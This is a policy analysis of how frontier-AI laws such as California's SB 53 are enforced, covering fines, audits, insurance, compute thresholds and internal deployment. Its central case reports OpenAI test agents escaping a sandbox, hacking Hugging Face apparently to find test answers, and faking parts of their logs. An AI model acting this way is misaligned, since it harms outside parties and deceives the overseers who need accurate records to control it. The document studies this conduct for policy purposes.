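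The watchdog has the stronger argument, though it has not proved a violation. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, the dispute is about whether its published summaries of its risk assessments were adequate. If it never assigned them, it appears to have broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53. The attorney general could find out which by asking to see the tiers.

Even if the state won completely, OpenAI would pay little. The maximum penalty would be $12 million if each of the four missing tiers counted as a separate violation for each of the three releases, or $3 million if each release counted once. It is unclear how much OpenAI saved by omitting the tiers, because writing one down costs almost nothing but a high tier could require expensive precautions.

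### The attorney general's case

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, but mainly over something else. His office was investigating an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, and Bonta sued on November 16. When it announced the subpoena, the office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

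The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, violated its internal policies and knowingly tested dangerous models without enough oversight.

The older laws have practical advantages for this case. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that SB 53 provides only for a fine when a developer disregards its framework, while Bonta also wants an order forcing OpenAI to stop the risky activities. The Unfair Competition Law allows such orders. It caps fines at $2,500 per violation, but California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. OpenAI has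 many millions of users, and the maximum fines for 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint, but it does not justify the testing.

The suit is evidence that California will confront a frontier developer. It is much weaker evidence that SB 53 has force, because Bonta could have brought a nuisance claim without that law. SB 53 may still help such cases indirectly, because it makes companies publish detailed safety statements, which gives prosecutors more to compare with what the companies did.

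### What the state can see

California knows little about whether developers obey SB 53. At a hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told the same hearing that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside researchers to whom it gave access, who agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

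Subpoenas have not solved the problem. Bonta says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. These are one side's allegations, but an attorney general with subpoena power, a public incident and an admission from the company was still struggling to get the basic facts four months later.

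Companies may also miss some violations themselves, and a fine for failing to report can't make a company report something that nobody there has seen. OpenAI says it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Without an outside victim, OpenAI might have taken longer to notice, or never noticed.

Outside watchdogs can check the published frameworks, as the Midas Project did, but not the confidential reports that go to the Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can report incidents to that office, but only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's fines. Attorney General Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. These hires should make enforcement somewhat more likely.

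Employees are the other obvious source of information. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who is eligible for SB 53's protections. The criticism is right about those protections, which exclude most engineers. But the act also preserves California's general whistleblower law for everyone else, including employees who report violations of SB 53 itself. A large developer that breaks its own framework violates the act, so an engineer outside the safety team who reports the breach to the state may still have some protection.

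Staff who do qualify have unusually strong protection in court. Once they show that their disclosure contributed to a dismissal or other retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. The company also cannot suspend an injunction in the employee's favour by appealing. These protections may still not be enough to persuade people to risk a career in a small industry.

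### New York City's hiring law

The best-measured example of an AI law going unenforced is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants rather than catastrophic risks. It has been enforceable since July 2023. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year's use could in theory cost an employer more than half a million dollars.

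For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

The researchers did not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially" assists human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is breaking the law.

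The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 examined New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's rules on hiring tools. The department relied on complaints and had received only two about these tools. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls about the tools did not reach the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

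If all 17 were real violations, the department caught about 6% of the violations at the companies it examined. An employer it never examined had almost no chance of being caught unless an applicant knew the law, recognised the software and reached the right office. Under those conditions, even a fine of half a million dollars would do little to deter employers.

Compliance with frontier AI rules is unlikely to be as low as these figures. New York had to watch a vast number of employers, while SB 53's main duties apply to a handful of well-known companies. Compute and revenue are also easier to verify than whether software "substantially" assists a recruiter. And the national press is more likely to report a breach by OpenAI than a missing notice on a retailer's careers page.

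SB 53 more closely resembles New York's law in relying on companies to recognise when a duty applies to them, especially when they decide whether something was a critical safety incident. If the Office of Emergency Services receives no incident reports in a year, that could mean there were no reportable incidents, that developers interpreted the definition narrowly, or that they broke the law by not reporting them. New York's experience is a good reason to expect this ambiguity to persist unless somebody with access to the companies investigates.

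### Regulators without powers

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance and strategies in 19 countries and the European Union, none of which hosts a frontier developer by the study's definition. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings, and only the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

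A related weakness was that the prohibitions dealt with what people do with AI systems nearly four times as often as with what the systems can do. According to Schwab and colleagues, this means enforcement cannot begin until harm occurs. Four in five of the responsible authorities also had mandates that predate general-purpose AI.

The study covers the rules as written, and its sample leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models. One argument for keeping evaluators separate from enforcement is that a laboratory may show an unreleased model more readily to a scientific institute than to an agency that can fine it. But another authority must still receive the findings and be able to act on them, and most of these jurisdictions don't have one with power over developers.

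In the EU, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, working through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a company up to the same 3% of turnover just for withholding information or refusing access to a model, which addresses the difficulty that Bonta describes in California.

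These powers are only four months old, and the Commission is slow to impose fines. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, it opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2025 into compliance. It is therefore too soon to judge the AI Office by its penalties. Its demands for documents and its evaluations of models will be better early signs of whether it is using its powers.

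Regulators may leave large powers unused for political reasons. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that the American government treats AI development as a matter of sovereignty. If the Commission fears retaliation from Washington, a maximum penalty of $2 billion could amount to very little in practice. The condition for deterrence then fails because p is too low, as it was in New York.

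### Making violations cost more

Larger fines are the most obvious remedy. California's failed SB 1047 would have set penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million. Fines this large would at least be comparable to what a developer might gain by cutting corners.

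The main objection to larger fines is that they deter little if companies are very unlikely to pay them, and they can make payment even less likely by giving companies more reason to hide violations. Under SB 53, larger fines would also give companies more reason to promise less in the frameworks they write. Legislators could avoid some of these problems by attaching the heaviest fines to duties that companies cannot write for themselves, such as answering the state's questions truthfully.

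Mandatory audits raise p directly because someone checks whether companies comply. But the Institute for Security and Technology warns that neither the evaluation methods nor a body of certified assessors exists yet, and expects building them to take years. Legislators dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 that would have started in 2030. That date allowed time for this work, but it is a very long wait for frontier AI. Auditors could start sooner with simple questions, such as whether OpenAI assigned the tiers it promised, because answering them requires access to documents more than new science.

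Harder audits would test the models themselves, and companies may be able to game the tests. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, consider a regulator that can see only a model's test results. The regulator wants to set incentives so that companies with non-compliant models expect to lose money by entering the market and companies with compliant ones expect to gain. They prove that this is possible only if any random mixture of non-compliant models would also be non-compliant.

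Checklists often violate this condition. Suppose a rule requires at least 65% on each of two tests. One model scores 90% and 50%, and another scores 50% and 90%, so both fail. A company that sends each question to one of the two at random will average 70% on both tests and pass, though it has improved neither model. The regulator could reject results like these, but it would then also reject a single model that scored 70% on both.

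Insurance would add a private enforcer with its own money at stake. The argument for it starts from the fact that a company cannot lose more than it has. If a developer worth $1 trillion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion. A company that considers only its own costs would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that would eliminate the danger.

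An insurer could push an AI company to take more care by inspecting it, charging more for dangerous practices or refusing cover. But insurance also weakens the company's incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance could still make frontier AI developers more careful overall if governments require cover specifically for catastrophes, encourage a specialised insurer or one that the developers own jointly, and stop each developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

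The main objection to an insurance mandate is that nobody knows how to price an event that has never happened. Critics whom Trout cites also point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information. No insurer could pay for $10 trillion in damage. A mandate would have to work through inspections, and too few people know how to inspect a frontier developer.

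Liability lets courts impose costs without waiting for a regulator, and damages are not capped at $1 million. The nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI took a similar route four days before Bonta did. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI models acted outside human control. They are seeking a court order because they cannot collect SB 53's fines. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which is hard when the main complaint is about a danger to everyone. The California Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it accepted that an organisation can count staff time diverted to dealing with the unlawful conduct as such a loss.

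Critics of liability usually object that it comes too late, because a court can award damages only after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue it. The Hugging Face intrusion partly answers this objection, because it did limited damage and still produced a major lawsuit. Courts may therefore get to rule on dangerous practices before they cause a disaster. But Bonta could sue only because the intrusion had become public. The state is still asking what happened in the other incidents that OpenAI mentioned.

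## Rules aimed at the wrong harm, system or stage

A company can obey a strict rule and remain just as dangerous if the rule doesn't address the source of the danger. Legislators can target the wrong harm, for example by requiring tests for biased answers when the danger is a cyberattack. They can cover the wrong systems, so that the dangerous model is exempt. Or they can choose the wrong stage of a model's life, for example by requiring checks at public release when the model could already do damage during testing.

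One rule can combine all three errors. For example, a rule might have inspectors test every large chatbot for bias before its release, with a $1 billion fine for any company that skips the test. Companies would comply, and the public would probably get fairer chatbots. But even with double the fine, the rule would do nothing about a small model that escaped from a company's test environment and attacked a hospital.

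Most rules are only partly off target, but the gaps in their coverage multiply. Suppose a rule deals with harms that make up 80% of the danger, covers systems responsible for 70% of it, and applies at stages where 50% of it arises. If these shares are independent, the rule covers 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%, of the danger. The rule in the worked example at the start was assumed to have 50% coverage and removed 1.8 percentage points of risk. With 28% coverage, it would remove about 1.0 percentage point.

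### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, because the filters would have distorted the result, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype that OpenAI used only internally, were supposed to stay in an isolated environment without internet access. They got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had asked them to hack, but not to attack another company.

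The models took 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between July 9 and July 13, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper that cites Politico. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down. OpenAI later told California legislators that it had found no evidence of access to its own customers' data, or of broad access to Hugging Face's.

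This incident was a small version of what people who fear loss of control had warned about. California already had a law on the subject, but the deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services testified on August 10 that OpenAI did not have to report the incident.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

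| Kind of incident | Key words of the statute | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights | "results in death or bodily injury" | Nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The damage was far too small |
| Loss of control | "causing death or bodily injury" | Nobody was hurt |
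| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

The incident did involve a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, both of which the law lists as possible sources of catastrophe. But the catastrophe category requires actual harm, on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier version of the bill described catastrophic risks as those causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California State Assembly. Lowering the casualty threshold does little to improve incident reporting if the most informative events are near misses.

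Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed. Soon after the incident, Arnold and Llerena examined that category's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) and found each of them uncertain.

The rule requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local reports that an investigation published in late August by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding makes it much easier to argue that the agents used deception.

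The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not to find out whether the agents would falsify their logs or attack an outside company. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that.

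The hardest condition to meet is that the behaviour must demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that the incident caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far less than the harm the statute describes. One could reply that risk concerns future harm, and that models that can leave a secure environment, attack a company for days and falsify the record make a disastrous attack more likely than it seemed before. The statute doesn't define how large an increase must be to count as material.

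The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the case was closer than the testimony suggested. The testimony came before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the logs.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is sensible for ordinary security problems, such as a hacked payroll system, which other laws cover. But at Hugging Face the attackers were the AI company's own models, acting outside its control, and loss of control is one of the dangers the law was written to address.

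Arnold and Llerena's deeper objection to the definition is that a developer must work out whether a model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has risen before it knows that it must report, although reports are supposed to help the state answer those questions. But the state will probably hear of an incident that kills people even without a report. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so an incident that isn't reportable in California isn't reportable there either.

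They would require reports of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a security failure. A report under SB 53 needs little more than a date, a short description, and the reasons the incident qualifies, so requiring more of them would add little work for companies. The extra work for the state is a better objection. Anthropic checked about 141,000 of its own test logs after the Hugging Face incident and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. If developers had to report every odd action in logs of that size, a small state office could miss the three that mattered. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies group less urgent events into periodic reports, which would reduce the problem, though companies would still have to decide which events were urgent.

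Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that the law seemed to leave "gaping holes" in what the state can learn, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Her committee's background paper for the hearing said the reporting duty covered death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but left out deception, the only category that might have applied.

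### Danger before release

Product safety laws usually take effect when a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that AI laws have inherited this approach, and so assume that companies finish developing a product before they use it and that the danger comes from customers using it.

Internal deployment doesn't fit these assumptions. A company's staff may use a "helpful-only" version of a model, which complies with any request. They may also let it change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei's statement that AI wrote about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. Models used this way help build their successors, so a hidden fault in one could affect later models before anyone outside the company has seen any of them.

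OpenAI's witness at the August hearing gave some support to this view, probably unintentionally. He said that the Hugging Face incident resulted from conditions that were not representative of normal deployment, including a highly persistent internal-only model and reduced safeguards. But such conditions are common before release, when most of the published safety information doesn't exist yet.

Kwon and Casper compare how four sets of rules deal with internal use. One of them, the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is only a bill.

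| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What officials learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, once a company builds the model into a system for its own use | A general safety framework and serious incidents. Detailed reports are due only when the model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but with an undefined trigger | Summaries of risk assessments, and critical safety incidents |
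| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined trigger | The same, plus a register of large developers |
| Federal bill | In part. Its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only outside the company | Code, training data and model weights, if officials know which company to ask |

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't define "extensively", which could depend on how many employees use the model, how many hours it runs or how important its work is. A company may gradually go from a few experiments to complete reliance on a model without ever making a decision that clearly requires a review.

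A model may also change faster than the reports about it. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change was large enough to count under the company's own criteria. An accurate summary of the January assessment would then mislead the state about what the model can do.

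The federal bill would let officials demand a model's code and weights, but only from a company that they knew had such a model. If a system never leaves the company, they may have no reason to ask.

The Hugging Face incident does not prove that SB 53 applies at the wrong stage, because the duty to report incidents also covers unreleased models, and the state's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use. If OpenAI did not have to report it, that was because too little harm resulted. SB 53's publication duties are a clearer example of a rule that applies at the wrong stage. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company never has to publish a transparency report for a prototype that stays inside the company.

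The European code is better on this point because companies that sign it must report serious cybersecurity breaches at any stage of a model's life, even if they cause no deaths and less than a billion dollars in damage. An incident like the one at Hugging Face would be more likely to require a report under the code.

Regulators in other fields already start work before a product is released. American nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before they test a medicine on people. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) similarly proposes AI rules that would apply to a developer's activities as a whole and might be triggered by its annual spending on research or computing. These rules could cover risks that have little to do with any particular model, such as an insider sabotaging the company's safety systems. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring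 of models during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The main difficulty in regulating internal use is that research and use overlap. An engineer who asks a new model to fix some code is both testing it and getting work done, and a rule broad enough to cover every dangerous internal use would also cover thousands of harmless experiments. For some harms, release is the right stage to regulate. A terrorist cannot get help from a model kept inside a company unless somebody steals it. Rules about misuse can therefore focus on release and on preventing theft, while rules about loss of control have to apply before release.

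### Compute thresholds

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would take

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations.

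President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made the figure prominent by using it as a provisional threshold for reporting to the federal government. It was higher than the estimates for any model released by then, so the rule would cover the next generation of models but not the existing one. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California kept the figure.

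Training methods have improved since 2023. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace has continued, developers could now get the performance that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 from about 4 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

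Distillation, in which a model is trained on the output of another, further weakens the link between computing power and capability. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, many of them written by a much larger model. The training takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of the threshold in California's SB 53, but the small model may acquire many of the large one's skills. SB 53 counts the computing power used for a model's original training and any later modifications. It doesn't mention distillation, so the company could argue that the larger model's training doesn't count.

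The statute also leaves out the computing power a company uses to run a model. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. If a thousand copies of the small model each write a million tokens while working on a problem, they use 2 × 10^20 operations, about one sixty-thousandth of the number used in training. But a thousand copies that can check and build on each other's work may solve problems that a single copy answering immediately cannot. The attack on Hugging Face was also carried out by hundreds of agents.

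An Anthropic witness told the August hearing that one model involved in the company's incidents was not a frontier model, and asked whether legislators should lower the threshold. She added that attackers now split their work into simple steps, give some of these to less capable models, and finish the attack with a frontier model. Stanford HAI warned in 2023 that developers might similarly evade a threshold by combining the outputs of several models that each fell below it.

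California's legislators knew that SB 53 left gaps. In its findings, they explained that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and conceded that those companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require another law.

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they are easy to apply as a first filter. A company can estimate its computing power before training begins, when there is no model to test. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider these advantages when it recommends new definitions: whether developers can tell early if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. *Issue Brief*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that capability thresholds can be linked to risk more directly than compute thresholds, though capabilities are also only an indirect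 measure of risk. A regulator could use both, choosing which models to test by the computing power used to train them and which safeguards to require by the test results.

A threshold of this kind does more harm when it misses a dangerous model, whose developer then has none of the duties, than when it covers a safe one, whose developer only has to publish some documents. The choice of threshold matters more in California than in Europe, because the European AI Office can add a smaller model without a new law, while California would have to pass one.

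### Safety staff and misdirected rules

A mis-targeted rule could also make AI more dangerous by taking up the time of people who would otherwise work on the real problem. In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, 1a3orn tells a story about a safety researcher whose company needs a regulator's approval for a new model. The regulator objects that the model is slightly worse than the last one at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads. The researcher thinks this hardly matters and is worried about capabilities nobody has explored properly, but her manager tells her to work only on the approval or lose her job. In the story, Congress passed the rules before a crucial invention, and nobody has begun to change them even though they are widely known to be out of date.

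The argument behind the story has four steps.

1. A company has a limited number of people who can work on safety.
2. A safety law obliges some of them to work on whatever the law requires.
3. Legislators will probably require the wrong things, because experts disagree about what AI safety involves and laws change slowly.
4. The law will therefore reduce the work that goes into the real dangers.

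As an analogy, 1a3orn mentions institutional review boards, the ethics committees that must approve much American research on human subjects. Researchers often complain that the boards demand elaborate paperwork for harmless studies. The boards can also get in the way of safety. A Johns Hopkins project had sharply reduced infections in Michigan's intensive care units with a simple checklist, but in 2007 federal officials objected that it needed a fuller ethics review. The researchers stopped collecting data, and the officials relented early the next year.

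That case shows that a rule meant to protect people can obstruct work that protects them, but not that the boards do more harm than good. The United States introduced these reviews after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A fair assessment would have to count the abusive studies that nobody proposed because a board would have rejected them, but there is no record of those studies.

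The analogy also fits some AI laws much better than others. An ethics board can stop a study until the researchers satisfy it, as the regulator in the story can stop a release. Under a licensing system, a company loses money every day it waits, so managers have a strong reason to move their best people onto the application. SB 53 doesn't require approval, and companies can use documents they already publish, so complying probably takes little of anyone's time.

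The first step is the weakest. If a law occupies 20 people on a safety team of 100, and the company hires 20 more to do the paperwork, the team's other work doesn't suffer. Lawyers and compliance staff can do much of the paperwork. But assessing whether a model might deceive its developer takes someone who understands alignment, and few people do. Technically demanding rules about the wrong subject therefore pose the greatest risk of diverting these experts. Equally demanding rules about the right subject would employ them usefully, so the objection depends mostly on the third step.

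Letting a regulator update the rules would help with that step, and Arnold and Llerena recommend a narrow power of this kind for incident reporting. 1a3orn anticipates such remedies and advises readers to check whether each one would have a similar problem. This one might, since officials who wrote the old rule may be reluctant to drop it. But a regulator can usually change a definition faster than a legislature can.

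### Disclosure, registration, licensing and audits

Guha and colleagues examined four popular kinds of AI rule in 2023 and explained, in a brief for Stanford HAI, how each might miss its target or be impossible to carry out.

Disclosure works only if someone can produce the required information and others can use it. The brief notes that federal agencies struggled even to list their own uses of AI, and that a Senate proposal relied on watermarks that might not yet work for text. Registration requires defining which systems must register, which raises the same problem as thresholds. According to the brief, a light version of registration would still have some value, because a regulator who hears about a fault in one model could look up others that might share it.

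They were more worried about licensing. It requires an agency, criteria for applicants and tests that models must pass before going on the market, which they expected to take months or years to establish. If the process is expensive, small groups that do useful safety research may drop out while the largest developers carry on. Audits can become a formality when the standards are flexible and the companies pay the auditors. The authors suggested that the government supervise AI auditors, as a public board already supervises the accountants who audit listed American companies.

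A shortage of experts affects all four. According to the brief, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government. This shortage makes elaborate rules riskier than simple ones, because officials who cannot judge whether a model is dangerous will tend to check what they can instead.

The authors recommend broader incident reporting than California's, covering troubling behaviour that has not yet hurt anybody, such as a model generating a biological pathogen. They also suggest that some catastrophic risks need no special AI law. Users can strip the safeguards from many models, so a government that fears AI-designed bioweapons might achieve more by tightening the rules for laboratories that provide the means of making them.

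### Which harms matter

People who expect AI systems to escape human control think rules about biased hiring or face recognition address the wrong harm. Eight members of Congress from California made the opposite complaint in a 2024 letter to Governor Newsom about SB 1047, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to Mission Local.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this side of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI, like electricity, to change the world profoundly but over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools and rearrange their work around them. That would give society time to find and correct mistakes. They also argue that people can control an imperfect system by monitoring it and restricting what it can do, as they already do with other machines, so safety doesn't depend mainly on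 getting a model's goals right. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the main risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that many defences belong outside the model. A request for a persuasive email might come from a marketing department or a fraudster, and the text alone may not reveal which. An email provider that filters suspicious messages is better placed to stop the fraud than the company that trained the model. They favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. They object to policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these concentrate power and leave everybody dependent on a few companies' precautions. On this account, a licensing system aimed at catastrophic misalignment would be mis-targeted.

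The Hugging Face incident can support either side. People who fear loss of control can say that models pursued a goal in a way their developer neither wanted nor noticed in time. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had removed its filters and secured the test badly, and that resilience worked because an ordinary company then detected the attack and stopped it. Later incidents would support Narayanan and Kapoor's reading if victims keep stopping such attacks easily as models improve, and would support the fear of losing control if attacks last longer and do more damage despite better security.

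The argument that slow adoption gives society time to correct mistakes is weakest for internal deployment. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise itself around AI, but developers are the first users of their own models and can give them important work within days, so that time may not exist inside these companies. Someone who accepts the rest of the argument could therefore still want rules about what frontier developers do internally.

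The dispute shows that calling a rule "mis-targeted" presupposes a view of the risk. Two people can agree on everything a rule does but disagree about whether it is aimed correctly, because they expect harm from different sources. Critics who call a rule mis-targeted should say which danger they have in mind. Otherwise a reader may think 1a3orn, Narayanan and Kapoor all support the same conclusion, when some of the remedies they would accept are nearly opposite.

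### Rules that are useful on either view

Legislators have to act before the dispute is settled, and the value of some rules depends less than that of others on how it is settled. In the made-up figures below, one rule cuts the harm from loss of control by 10%, another cuts all other AI harm by 10%, and a third cuts both by 6%. Each entry is the share of total AI harm that the rule prevents.

| Rule | If loss of control causes 80% of the harm | If it causes 20% | Average |
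|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts loss of control by 10% | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| Cuts other harms by 10% | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Cuts both by 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

A legislature that gives both views equal weight should choose the third rule, although people on each side would prefer another. Taking the average assumes that the total harm is the same on either view. Anyone who thinks loss of control could kill everyone will reject that assumption, and may prefer the first rule even if they consider that outcome unlikely.

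Incident reporting with a lower threshold is a good candidate for the third kind of rule. The reports should contain early signs of catastrophic misalignment if it is a real danger. Otherwise they should show that the incidents have ordinary causes, in which case legislators can spend their effort elsewhere. *Trust but Verify* makes a similar case for SB 53 as a source of evidence. Whistleblower protection also fits, because legislators can protect employees who reveal a danger without having to predict what the danger will be.

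Security rules are also useful on either view. A well-secured test environment stops both a model that has learned the wrong goal and one that is following careless instructions. Better defences elsewhere also help against human attackers. The Anthropic witness told the August hearing that intruders had broken into roughly 30 water systems in Minnesota in a single night, with no known use of AI. The control equipment was directly reachable from the internet, and she recommended firewalls and passwords. A rule requiring those would protect the water supply against attacks by people or AI.

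None of this settles whether to adopt licensing or a ban on large training runs. A legislature would need to believe the danger was serious before it adopted such burdensome rules. And reports and passwords will not be enough if AI systems become able to defeat the security that now contains them.

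## Whether a regulator can certify alignment that nobody knows how to achieve

A well-aimed and strictly enforced law can still fail if obeying it doesn't make AI systems safer. Some critics expect any law that relies on certification to fail this way. Certification here means a finding by a regulator or auditor that a model is safe enough to train, use or release. These critics doubt that anyone could honestly make such a finding about a system far more capable than people. Their argument has four steps.

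1. A safety standard works only if some developer can meet it and a regulator can tell who has.
2. No known method would reliably align AI systems far more capable than people.
3. No known test would reliably show whether such a system was aligned.
4. A regulator must therefore either accept evidence that doesn't establish alignment, and pass some unsafe systems, or insist on evidence that nobody can supply, and pass none.

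A standard that nobody can meet leads to different results from one that nobody can check. People often miss this difference because they merge the second and third premises into the statement that alignment is unsolved.

| | A regulator can check alignment | A regulator cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Some developer can achieve it** | Certification works | Aligned and misaligned systems get the same certificate |
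| **No developer can achieve it** | Every application fails, which amounts to a ban | Unsafe systems get certificates |

If developers cannot align their systems but a regulator can detect this, the regulator can refuse to certify them. Certification is meant to do this, and only people who want the systems built will call the result a failure. If nobody can check whether a system is aligned, a company might align one without knowing it.

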